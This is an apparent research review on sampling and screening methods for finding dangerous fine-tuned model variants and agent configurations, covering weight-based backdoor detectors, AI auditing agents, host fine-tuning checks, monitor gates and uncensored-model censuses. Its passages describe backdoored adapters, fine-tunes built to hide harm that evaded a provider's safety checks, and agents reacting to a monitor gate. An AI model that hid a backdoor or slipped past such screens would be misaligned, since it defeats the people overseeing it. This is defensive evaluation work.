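The next table shows the average rank of the model that each method chose, over 100 repetitions.

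| Tree | Equal split, 50 questions | Ordinary halving, 50 | Modified halving, 50 | Modified halving, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 91 | 41 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82 | 30 | 3.6 | 15.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 115 | 30 | 3.0 | 15.4 |

With 50 questions per model, the modified method typically picked a model in or near the top three. On average, its pick scored within 0.3 points of the best model in three of the trees and within 1.1 points in the Llama tree.

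### Why it is harder to rule out danger

A near miss is acceptable when searching for the best model, since the third-best maths model is almost as useful as the best. But a search for dangerous variants has to find all of them, because any it misses remain dangerous.

Ordinary questions also reveal differences in skill. The Llama gem and the popular model score about one maths question in eight apart, so 50 questions will usually reveal a difference. A dangerous variant, however, may behave like its relatives on nearly every prompt. If its fault appears on one prompt in 1,000, 50 questions will reveal it about 5% of the time, and a first round of ten questions about 1%. Sequential halving would usually drop such a variant in the first round along with the harmless ones.

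The two searches also end in different claims. "This model is very good at maths" is about one model, and anyone can check it by asking that model more questions. To claim that "none of these variants is dangerous", an evaluator has to be right about all of them, including those dropped after ten questions. Someone who plants a harmful behaviour also often has a reason to hide it, whereas people who make a skilled model have no reason to hide the skill.

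Asking each variant a few questions is still a good way to find those that comply openly with harmful requests. A tester could run sequential halving with the ranking reversed, so that each round keeps the variants with the most harmful answers.

### Reading the weights

Some variants have a backdoor, meaning they behave normally until a secret phrase appears in the prompt. A tester who doesn't know the phrase has almost no chance of triggering the backdoor with questions. But the backdoor is in the weights even when it isn't triggered, so a test that inspects the weights could in principle find it.

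Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built such a screen for adapters. An adapter changes several tables of weights in each layer of a model. The screen looks at four of these in one layer, the tables that control attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others. A standard calculation splits the change in each table into independent directions, each with a strength called a singular value. The screen then records five statistics for each table:

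- the largest singular value
- the overall size of the change
- the largest singular value as a share of their sum
- the entropy of those shares, which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the individual changes, which is high when a few of them are extreme

If a change has singular values of 6, 2, 1 and 1, the largest has a share of 0.6 and the entropy is 1.09. If all four values are equal, the share is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. The researchers expected backdoored adapters to look more like the first case, because a simple link from a phrase to a response can dominate the change.

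Four tables with five statistics each give 20 numbers per adapter. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, to 400 clean and 100 tampered adapters. They did this separately for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They then tested each formula on another 50 clean and 50 tampered adapters from the same family, and it classified all 100 correctly.

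A test that raises no false alarms on 50 clean adapters could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, by the rule of three. In a family of 100,000 adapters, that would be up to 6,000 false alarms.

More seriously, the result may not hold for adapters made by other people. The team made its test adapters the same way as its training adapters, with the same two types of trigger and with data sets it had already used for training. Public adapters differ in data, size, settings and the layers they change. In the team's experiments, a combined measure of how well clean and tampered adapters separate ranged from 0.07 to 0.79 depending on the layer. The most informative statistic also differed between the three families, so a tester has to collect labelled adapters and fit a new formula for each family.

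The screen is likely to produce both false positives and false negatives. It could flag a harmless adapter trained on one narrow, repetitive task, because a single direction might dominate that adapter's change too. It could miss a harmful behaviour that isn't a simple response to a phrase, because that behaviour might not leave the same pattern. For example, the formula wasn't fitted to detect adapters that openly remove refusals. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the screen, and they leave tests on adapters that differ more from the training set to future work. A first check would be to fit the formula on one type of trigger and test it on the other, and then to try it on adapters from several unconnected teams.

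*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) avoids part of this problem with a method that needs no labelled examples. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and takes the 20 strongest directions of change from each of two weight matrices in every layer. As the fine-tuned model runs on ordinary conversations, the method records how closely the model's activations align with each direction and flags any conversation whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

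The researchers tried this on nine kinds of backdoored model, most of which other teams had made. The program flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered answers in eight cases and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. They think it missed more in the ninth because that model's trigger words were common in the ordinary conversations. On three models whose developers had tried to remove their knowledge of a topic, the program flagged 36% to 95% of answers about that topic.

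This method should transfer better to unfamiliar makers, since it doesn't learn from examples of tampering. But it flags conversations rather than models, and it can detect a backdoor only if someone uses the trigger during monitoring. It therefore suits a company monitoring a model in use better than a tester sorting 100,000 variants. It also needs many conversations to guarantee a low false-alarm rate. After n conversations, the guaranteed limit on that rate is about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% requires about 256,000 conversations, although the rates in the experiments were often well below the guaranteed limit.

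The directions can also hint at what a fine-tune's maker trained it to do. Zhong and Raghunathan found far more directions related to emoji in Qwen 2.5 than in two other official models. They then gave the three models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, and Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% and 6% for the others. A tester could use these hints to sort undocumented variants into groups before sampling.

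A third method runs the model briefly but generates no text. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) gives the base model and the fine-tune the same 10 to 30 prompts and measures how far their internal states differ, after filtering out differences of style. On a small Qwen model, the score almost perfectly separated clean fine-tunes from those with 1% harmful medical advice in their training data. At 5% harmful data, the method scored at least 0.95 on three of four model families, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

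The results for one family may not apply to another, since Parekh's formula puts the smallest detectable share of harmful data at 0.3% for the Qwen model but 4.5% for one of the others. The prompts also came from the same field as the harmful data, but a tester who screens a whole family doesn't know which field to ask about.

### Inspection by an AI auditor

Unlike a fixed list of questions, an AI agent can follow up on suspicious results. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 inspect eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes of OpenAI models. The harmful ones were made with published methods for hiding harm, and several looked fairly safe on an ordinary benchmark. Depending on the experiment, the auditor could read the training data, question the fine-tune and its base model, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests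 or write code. It then gave each fine-tune a risk score from 0 to 10.

Each fine-tune went through 20 separate audits per set of tools, which makes 160 audits of harmful fine-tunes and 100 of harmless ones. The table shows the share of audits of harmful fine-tunes that scored above each of three cut-offs, which allow different rates of false alarms.

| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
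|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The study reports a 56.2% detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate. That 1% is one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes, and allowing none would lower the detection rate to 6.2%. The study also included only five harmless fine-tunes, so it provides little evidence about false alarms on the thousands of different harmless fine-tunes in a real family.

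Some of the false alarms can be explained. A fine-tune for Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. The auditor also gave high scores to a fine-tune on proteins and disease because it classified the training data as false medical information.

Combining several audits caught more harmful fine-tunes. In one version, ten auditors had access to the training data and both models, and another auditor read their reports and investigated further. This detected 49.4% of harmful fine-tunes with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single auditor with the same tools. Models newer than Claude Sonnet 4 would probably detect more.

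A simple audit cost about $1, so auditing 100,000 variants would cost about $100,000, and the version with ten auditors would cost more than $1 million. But most makers of public variants don't disclose their training data, so an outside tester would usually have only the models and a benchmark. With either of those alone, the auditor detected fewer than a fifth of the harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false-alarm rate.

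### Checks by companies that host fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes models for customers has the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model, so it can screen every variant made on its service. According to its guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI tests each finished fine-tune in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, violence and instructions for illegal acts. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which category it failed. The guide doesn't give the pass marks or the number of test prompts, and it advises customers to run their own evaluations as well.

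Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for fine-tunes of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Before training, Microsoft screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and looks for the same four kinds of content. Customers can't change the thresholds. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer who pauses training can use the unfinished model only after safety evaluations. The same guide lists open models that customers can fine-tune, such as Qwen-32B, but doesn't specify whether they go through the same evaluations.

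These checks should catch fine-tunes that are openly harmful, but they may miss those whose harm is hidden. Egler and colleagues made their eight harmful fine-tunes through OpenAI's service, and all eight evaded the defences in place at the time. The guides don't give a detection rate for either company's checks.

The checks can also change without notice. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a previously passing data set now failed with the same settings. The customer was told that OpenAI had released an update to fix the problem. The number of models blocked in one month may therefore not be comparable with the number blocked in the next.

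Microsoft records only whether a model may be deployed, so nobody can later apply a stricter threshold to the old results. Every fine-tune that customers can use has passed the test. To learn how many of those are harmful, the company would have to test a random sample of them more thoroughly.

OpenAI will soon have no new fine-tuned models to check. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026 and will end new fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tunes of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base models on 14 January. Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o for its current customers, according to its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

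### Combining a screen with a sample

A screen with unknown error rates can still make a sample more informative. In two-phase sampling, the tester screens every variant, then draws random samples from both the flagged and the cleared groups for full tests. This is stratified sampling, with the groups defined by screening results instead of metadata.

Suppose 1% of the 100,000 variants are dangerous, and the screen has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

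| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Cleared | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |

Most flagged variants are harmless, as is usual when a trait is rare, but 15.4% are dangerous, compared with 0.11% of the cleared ones. Running the full test on a thousand flagged variants would find about 154 dangerous ones, whereas testing a thousand chosen at random from the whole family would find about ten.

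The tester estimates the prevalence as in any stratified sample, with weights of 0.0585 for the flagged group and 0.9415 for the cleared one. A simple random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. With 500 tests in each group, the standard error is

√(0.0585² × 0.154 × 0.846 / 500 + 0.9415² × 0.00106 × 0.999 / 500)

or about 0.17 points. A simple random sample would need about 3,600 tests to match that.

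Half of the tests go to cleared variants, even though only one in 940 of them is dangerous, because only these tests can show how many dangerous variants the screen misses. If the tester used all 1,000 tests on flagged variants and counted the cleared ones as safe, the estimate would be 0.9% instead of 1%. That error is small only because the screen is good. If its sensitivity on real variants were 50%, the same procedure would give 0.5%, and the tester could not detect the mistake from the results, since tests of flagged variants reveal only false alarms.

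If the test had a sensitivity of 50%, a sample of 500 cleared variants would include at least one dangerous variant 93% of the time. At a sensitivity of 90%, the sample would include none about 59% of the time. If the sample included none, the tester could say with 95% confidence that at most about 560 dangerous variants remain among the cleared ones.

The estimate also changes in large steps, because each dangerous variant found in the cleared sample represents about 188 in the family. It is about 0.9% if the tester finds none, 1.1% with one, and 1.3% with two. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors is unreliable with so few cases, so the tester should report an exact upper limit for the cleared group as well.

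A weaker screen helps less. A screen with the auditing agent's rates of 56.2% detection and 1% false alarms would clear 438 of the 1,000 dangerous variants. Splitting the tests equally between flagged and cleared variants would give a standard error of 0.29 points, hardly better than no screen. The best split, about 100 tests for flagged variants and 900 for cleared ones, would lower it to 0.23.

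In the running example, loading a variant and asking it 25 questions at ten cents a prompt costs $22.50, so screening the whole family would cost $2.25 million, more than the full tests themselves. To estimate prevalence, a tester can screen a random 10,000 variants for $225,000, then test 500 flagged and 500 cleared ones, and still get a standard error of about 0.17 points. A tester who wants to find as many dangerous variants as possible has to screen the whole family, which makes methods that only read the weights more attractive.

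Two-phase sampling also reduces the risk of relying on a detector trained on only one team's adapters. If the detector works poorly on other people's adapters, the estimate will be less precise, but random draws from both groups will keep it unbiased, as they do when metadata is wrong.

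## How can the combinations of agent settings be sampled?

Once a tester has chosen an agent's settings and their possible values, they can list every combination, even if nobody has built most of them. That list is a complete sampling frame. No complete list is available for fine-tunes, which exist only once someone has trained them.

Each setting that can be on or off, such as web access, memory or permission to run commands, doubles the number of possible configurations. Ten such settings make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations, and twenty make more than a million. Fully testing all 1,024 at $1,995 each would cost about $2.04 million, the whole budget of the running example, and would cover only one fine-tune.

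### Full and fractional factorial designs

In a full factorial design, the tester runs every combination. To find the effect of web access, they compare the average of the 512 configurations that have it with the average of the 512 that don't. They can use the same 1,024 tests to measure the effects of the other nine settings. Changing one setting at a time from a default takes only 11 configurations, but if the tester splits the tests equally between them, they need 5.5 times as many tests in total to measure each effect as precisely as the full factorial design does.

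A full factorial also shows interactions, where the effect of one setting depends on another. In a fractional factorial, the tester runs only a regular fraction of the grid and can't measure some of the interactions. Suppose an agent fulfils 50% of harmful requests when it has both web access and memory, and 10% otherwise, regardless of its time limit. These three settings have eight combinations, and the tester runs four of them.

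| Web access | Memory | Long time limit | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Off | 10% |
| Off | On | Off | 10% |
| Off | Off | On | 10% |
| On | On | On | 50% |

The average is 30% with the long time limit and 10% without it, so the long limit seems to add 20 points. But in these four tests, the limit is long exactly when web access and memory are both on or both off, so the tester can't separate its effect from the interaction between web access and memory. Statisticians call such effects aliased. To separate them, the tester would have to run the four missing combinations.

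If interactions among three or more settings are negligible, a well-chosen 128 of the 1,024 combinations of ten settings are enough to estimate the effect of every setting and the interaction between every pair. With 32 combinations, the effects of single settings can still be separated from pair interactions, but some pair interactions are aliased with each other, meaning that their effects can't be told apart. With 16, the effects of single settings are aliased with pair interactions.

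Researchers have begun to use small designs of this kind on language models. *TCARD* (2026) screens 15 optional parts of a prompt, such as a role or a worked example, with exactly three in each prompt. Each design uses 21 of the 455 possible prompts. Each prompt contains three pairs of parts, so 21 prompts contain at most 63 of the 105 possible pairs. Such a design can help rank the parts by average effect, but it provides no direct evidence about at least 42 of the pairs.

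### Covering arrays

A tester who only wants to find faults can use far fewer tests. A covering array of strength 2 is a set of tests in which any two settings take every possible pair of values at least once. For ten on-off settings, six tests are enough. In the table, 1 means on and 0 means off.

| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
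| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every setting is off in test 1 and on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two sets of three tests out of five share at least one test, so any two settings are both on in at least one test. Each set also includes a test that the other lacks, so each setting is on in some test where the other is off. Both settings are off in test 1. There are ten ways to choose three tests out of five, so six tests can cover ten settings but not eleven.

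According to the survey *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, the largest number of on-off settings that N tests can cover is the number of ways to choose N/2 tests (rounded up) from N − 1. For example, eight tests can cover 35 settings, which have about 34 billion combinations. When settings have more than two values, or some combinations are impossible, testers use programs such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

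A covering array finds faults caused by pairs of settings, but its failure rate does not estimate the failure rate across the grid. If the agent fails whenever A and B are both on, it fails in 25% of the grid but in 33% of the array (tests 2 and 3). If it instead fails whenever A and J are both on, it still fails in 25% of the grid but in only 17% of the array (test 4). A covering array only has to contain each combination at least once, whereas an orthogonal array, the basis of regular fractional factorials, contains each one equally often (NIST slides, 2016).

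The six tests can also miss faults that need three settings, because they can't cover all eight combinations of three on-off settings. The guarantee for pairs holds only if the fault appears every time the pair does, a condition that JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* includes in its definition. Agents are less predictable than that. If A and J together cause a failure in 30% of runs, running each test once has a 30% chance of revealing it, and running each five times has an 83% chance.

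Random sampling is a reasonable alternative here. Six random configurations include any particular pair of values 82% of the time, and eleven include it 96% of the time. Random sampling also gives the tester a rough estimate of the failure rate.

### A grid with known answers

Software engineers have compared these methods on a grid where they knew every result. In *Test them all, is it worth it?*, Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017) studied JHipster, a program that generates web applications from a user's choice of database, login method and other options. They left out a proprietary database and made a few other changes, then built and tested all 26,256 valid configurations. Two people spent four months building the test system, and 80 machines then ran it for four nights.

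Of these configurations, 9,376 (35.7%) failed, nearly all because of six faults. Pairs of options caused five of the faults, and a combination of four options caused the other. No option caused a fault by itself. The next table shows what smaller samples would have found. The figures for random samples and for the two methods with 34 tests are averages over many draws.

| Method | Tests | Share that failed | Faults found, out of 6 |
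|---|---|---|---|
| One option on, the rest off | 34 | 36.8% | 3.1 |
| One option off, the rest on | 34 | 22.6% | 2.4 |
| Covering array, pairs | 41 | 34.1% | 5 |
| Random | 41 | 35.7% | 4.5 |
| Covering array, triples | 126 | 41.3% | 6 |
| Random | 126 | 35.7% | 5.3 |
| Covering array, sets of four | 374 | 43.0% | 6 |
| Random | 374 | 35.7% | 5.6 |

The covering arrays found slightly more faults than random samples of the same size. Their advantage was greatest for rare pairs of settings. One fault, which occurred when the MongoDB database was combined with social login, affected 128 configurations, or 0.5%. An array that covers all pairs always includes that pair, but a random sample of 41 configurations would include it only about 18% of the time.

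The random samples were better than the arrays for estimating the failure rate. Their estimates match the true rate on average, and the tester can calculate the standard error, which is about 8 points with 41 tests and 2 points with 374. The array for pairs came close to the true rate by luck. The array with 374 tests was 7 points too high, more than three times the standard error of a random sample of that size.

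### Repeated runs of one configuration

JHipster's faults appeared every time their options were combined, whereas an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured how much this matters with a full factorial. Their agents had to find and operate published scientific models for four tasks: estimating the redshift of galaxies from images, answering astronomy questions, classifying stretches of DNA and predicting how RNA folds. They varied five settings:

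- information about the right scientific model (none, its name, how to load it, or a full recipe)
- reasoning (none, discarded after each step, or kept)
- instructions to check the answer (four strengths)
- time limit (5, 10 or 20 minutes)
- size of the underlying Qwen3.5 model (three sizes)

This makes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. The experiment ran each configuration five times on each of four tasks, for a total of 8,640 runs. At list prices, the models' text cost only about $2,000 in total.

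In 42% of configurations across the tasks, the agent finished some runs but not others. The share ranged from 18% on the astronomy questions to 72% on RNA folding. On the three tasks where the scientific model was better than the agent's own model, differences between configurations explained only 39% of the variance in scores among finished runs. The rest came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

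Averaging five runs per configuration raises the reliability of a comparison between configurations from 0.39 to 0.76, calculated with the same formula as the weight w for tested relatives. If only runs that made a serious attempt at the task are counted, reliability rises from 0.46 to 0.81. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison takes about five runs. A tester who only wants the average over the grid should spend most of the budget on testing more configurations rather than repeating runs, just as testing more variants is usually better than using more prompts.

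*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) describes a full factorial design of 144 configurations with one run each. The estimate of a setting's average effect can still be fairly precise, because it combines many runs. But the tester can't tell whether a single surprising result comes from the configuration or from chance.

### What changing one setting at a time would miss

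The next table shows how much each setting affected scores in the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues. Each figure is the difference between a setting's best and worst average scores, divided by the standard deviation across repeated runs.

| Setting | DNA | Galaxies | RNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 1.93 | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Model size | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.25 |
| Reasoning | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
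| Time limit | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Instructions to check | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Information mattered most on all three tasks. But the order of importance depends partly on the values the researchers chose, since information ranged from nothing to a full recipe and time only from 5 to 20 minutes. It also depends on the model, since the time limit mattered most when they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 5. The experiment measured success at scientific tasks, so different settings could matter most for harmful behaviour.

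Changing one setting at a time would test only 13 of the 432 configurations. The galaxy task shows what this could miss. On that task, a perfect score is 1, and an agent that gave the average redshift for every galaxy would score 0.

| Information | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| How to load the model | −0.61 | −0.38 |
| Full recipe | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Suppose the tester starts with no information and five minutes. Adding only time or only loading instructions lowers the score, so the tester would reject both changes. Made together, they raise the score to −0.38, whereas adding the two separate losses would predict −0.89. The tester would still discover that the full recipe works best, but not that the effect of time can reverse.

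These figures are averages over the other three settings, and the evidence for this interaction is borderline (p = 0.055). The interaction between information and model size on RNA folding is much clearer.

A longer time limit also seemed to hurt the small model and help the large one. Going from 5 to 20 minutes lowered the small model's average score by 0.067 and raised the large model's by 0.025, on a scale where 1 means matching the scientific model. Part of the small model's drop occurs because the averages include only finished runs, and a longer limit lets more weak runs finish. Among configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit, the small model scored 0.81 with 5 minutes and 0.82 with 20.

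### Random draws from a very large grid

A full factorial is infeasible when the grid has millions of combinations. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, sampled at random instead. Their benchmark, DigiWorld, tests agents that operate phone apps. It has 387 scenarios, such as sending money to a contact, and more than 8,000 configurations per scenario, or over 3.2 million in all. They vary the agent's surroundings (the details of the task, the data in the app, the colour theme and the starting screen) rather than the agent's own settings, but the sampling problem is the same.

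Testing a single configuration of each task can be very misleading. The researchers recorded successful runs by a leading model and replayed the same actions regardless of what was on the screen. On OSWorld, an older benchmark where every task has one fixed starting state, the replay succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On DigiWorld, the replay succeeded 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%.

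D'Oro and colleagues report that evaluating each model takes 7,740 runs, 20 for each scenario. Even if every run used a different configuration, the runs would cover less than 0.25% of the grid, but that is enough to estimate an average.

The margin of error has to account for every level of the sampling. In a simulation, 95% intervals that accounted only for random variation between repeated runs contained the true value 17% of the time. Adding the variation from the choice of configurations raised this to 56%, and adding the variation from the choice of scenarios raised it to 95%.

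### Testing a change to an agent

Often a company has already run one configuration for months and wants to evaluate a similar one. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how old logs can reduce the number of new tests. Its main example is a gate, a program that blocks an agent's commands when a monitor rates them as risky.

The tester replays each logged episode up to the first step where the new gate would act differently from the old one. If there is no such step, the tester keeps the logged outcome. If the new gate would end the episode there, the tester counts the episode by a rule fixed in advance. If the gate would instead refuse a command and let the agent try again, the log has no record of what would happen next. The tester sorts these episodes into strata, for example by the step at which the gate first acts, and reruns a random sample from each stratum, starting from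 a saved copy of the agent's state.

Suppose a log has 1,000 episodes. Replay determines the outcomes of 800, and 20 of those are harmful. The other 200 are undetermined, with 100 in an early stratum and 100 in a late one. The tester reruns 50 from each stratum and sees no harm. A sample of 50 would miss every harmful episode 1.3% of the time if the stratum contained six, and 0.6% of the time if it contained seven. With an allowed error of 1.25% per stratum, the tester can rule out seven but not six, so the upper limit is six harmful episodes in each stratum, or 32 in the whole log including the 20 already known. Allowing a further 2.5% for chance in the log itself gives an upper limit of about 4.5% on the probability of harm in future episodes, with at least 95% confidence.

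The guarantee holds only if nothing else about the system changes and the agent does not react to the new gate before the gate acts. The rule for stopped episodes must also be right, reruns from saved states must behave like live runs, and the episodes must be independent. The agent can easily react to the gate too early. When Zhao and colleagues announced the gate in the agent's prompt, episodes ended early more often than the replay had predicted.

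A test of the method used a log of 7,200 episodes and two gates that let the agent retry. The log alone put the probability of harm between 24% and 34% for one gate and between 10% and 45% for the other. Adding reruns gave estimates of 27.9% and 15.8%, compared with 28.8% and 16.5% in live tests. With the log already collected, the reruns took 15% as many calls to the agent as testing both gates live.

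The method helps much less when the model itself changes. A new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, so none of its results could be taken from the log. A company that replaces the fine-tuned model inside its agent can therefore expect to repeat most of the testing.

### Possible agents and agents in use

A grid contains only the settings that someone thought to vary. In the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, telling the agent to check its answer made almost no difference. A tool that scored the agent's answer on request was not among the original settings, but it raised scores on every task for both models they tried it with.

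Even a complete grid of the agents that people could build doesn't show which ones they use. JHipster's developers tested 12 configurations after every code change, and chose them largely by popularity, based on anonymous user reports. All 12 worked, although 35.7% of the configurations in the full grid failed. The most common faulty pair of options included Gradle, a build tool found in fewer than 20% of installations. The developers told Halin and colleagues that a missed fault in a very popular option could force an emergency release, but one in a rarely used option would not.

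But the 12 successes are weak evidence about the failure rate among users. Even if they had been random draws from real installations, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. A larger random sample of the configurations people run, weighted by use, would give a better estimate.

As with downloads, weighting by use can lower or raise the rate. Suppose an agent fails whenever two particular on-off settings are both on, and users choose each setting independently. The fault affects 25% of possible agents. If 10% of users turn on each setting, it affects 1% of the agents in use, and if 90% do, it affects 81%.

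## What can be said of variants that are on no list?

In the running example, the list of 100,000 variants was assumed to cover the whole family, but real lists of fine-tunes are incomplete. Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many variants are missing from a list, but someone has to test some of the missing variants to learn how they behave.

### Errors in the list

Private variants are probably the largest gap. Delangue (2026), the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote in May that half the models and data sets on the site are private and that this share has been rising. The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast, with users creating new AI repositories* gave a similar ratio when the site passed one million public models. Neither figure includes models that companies keep on their own machines.

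Public variants also come and go. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked publicly accessible servers running Ollama, a program for using models on one's own computer. Over 362 days, the servers offered models under 26,087 different names. The median name was visible on 18 days, and 10.8% of names appeared on a single day. If a variant stays on a hosting site for only 18 days, a tester who copies the site's list once a year has about a 5% chance of finding it.

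Some entries on the list are not variants. *Learning From the Best* (2026) crawled Hugging Face in February 2026 and found 2,669,509 public repositories. Many small ones had no model files, so the study dropped everything under 300 mebibytes. It also dropped repositories less than 180 days old, which left 967,002. The size rule may suit a study of popularity, but it would not suit a study of variants because it also removes many adapters. A rank-16 adapter that changes 128 tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes up only about 34 megabytes.

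Sampling from the full list and sorting the entries afterwards is safer. If 300 of 1,000 random entries are empty, a list of 100,000 contains about 70,000 real variants, and the other 700 entries are a random sample of them. A variant that exists but fails to load still counts as part of the family, not as an empty entry.

A tester who builds the family from declared parents will never sample a variant whose parent is missing, and a variant whose derivation method is missing will be put in the wrong group. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence and derivation method fields empty. They trained a program to fill the gaps from each model's tags and configuration file, which describes the model's structure.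 This raised the number of lines of descent with a known method from 31,795 to 131,788. Some of the new labels will be wrong because the program always makes a guess, but a wrong method does little harm to a stratified estimate of the family average.

### A census of models with their safety removed

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (September 2026), the security company 10a Labs tried to count the public models whose makers had deliberately removed safety training. It searched Hugging Face with 43 terms that strongly suggest such a model and 12 whose meaning depends on context, including some in Chinese and Japanese. It also collected every repository from 15 makers already known for such models. This produced 17,727 candidates dated from January 2024 to early March 2026.

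GPT-5 then sorted the candidates in a single pass. It rejected 5,367 and kept 12,360: 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 harmful data sets.

The search has several blind spots:

- It covers only public repositories on Hugging Face, so it leaves out private models, downloads from makers' own sites and other hosts such as ModelScope.
- It finds models by what their makers write. A maker who gives an unsafe model a neutral name and an empty card will escape it, unless that maker is one of the 15. Most makers are obscure, and 61% of the 1,055 or more that 10a Labs identified had published only one such model.
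- It looks for intent. A fine-tune that lost its refusals by accident would not appear, while one whose maker tried to remove them and failed would.

The totals count repositories, and the number of distinct models can differ greatly from that count. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one maker's 192 originals. Suppose 100 unsafe originals have nine copies each and 900 safe ones have one copy each. Then 10% of the originals are unsafe, compared with 36% of the repositories. A tester who samples repositories but wants to estimate the share of originals that are unsafe can weight each result by one divided by the number of repositories that hold that original or a copy of it.

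### How far could the classifier move the total?

10a Labs did not measure GPT-5's error rates, but a study that used an older model gives an idea of how much they could matter. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 the descriptions of 2,436 models, half of them uncensored (without working safeguards), and it classified 85.4% correctly. The published recall equals this accuracy, which suggests that the researchers averaged their figures over both classes. If so, the accuracy and precision imply that Llama classified about 99% of one class and 72% of the other correctly, but it is impossible to tell from these figures which class was which.

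The table applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to the 10a Labs candidates under different error rates.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True items among the 17,727 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 12,360 |
| 95% | 95% | 12,700 |
| 99% | 72% | 10,400 |
| 72% | 99% | 17,200 |

GPT-5 is a stronger model than Llama 3.3, so its error rates are probably lower than those in the last two rows. But a tester would need both error rates, since the same average accuracy is consistent with a total of 10,400 or 17,200. Having people read 200 random items that GPT-5 kept and 200 that it rejected would settle most of this. Each mistake found among the kept items would represent about 62 in the total, and each mistake among the rejected items about 27.

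No such check can recover models that the search never returned. The same limit applies to the classifier that Lin and colleagues built, which identified 98.9% of the test models correctly. Their uncensored test models came from a public directory and from models tagged "uncensored", so the figure applies to models that someone had labelled. The classifier also uses a model's parents and training data, so it can recognise an uncensored model that isn't labelled as one, but it has little evidence to use if the maker leaves those out too.

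### Do independent counts agree?

Three other counts cover similar models. Sokhansanj searched with 18 keywords and kept ambiguous cases. Lin and colleagues searched by keyword and by the names of well-known models, and also used a directory and a list of models used in web applications. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported how many models Hugging Face listed under one removal method, a number that had risen from about 600 in 2024.

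| Source | Date | Models counted |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Data to July 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Published October 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Data to March 2026 | 12,182, without data sets |
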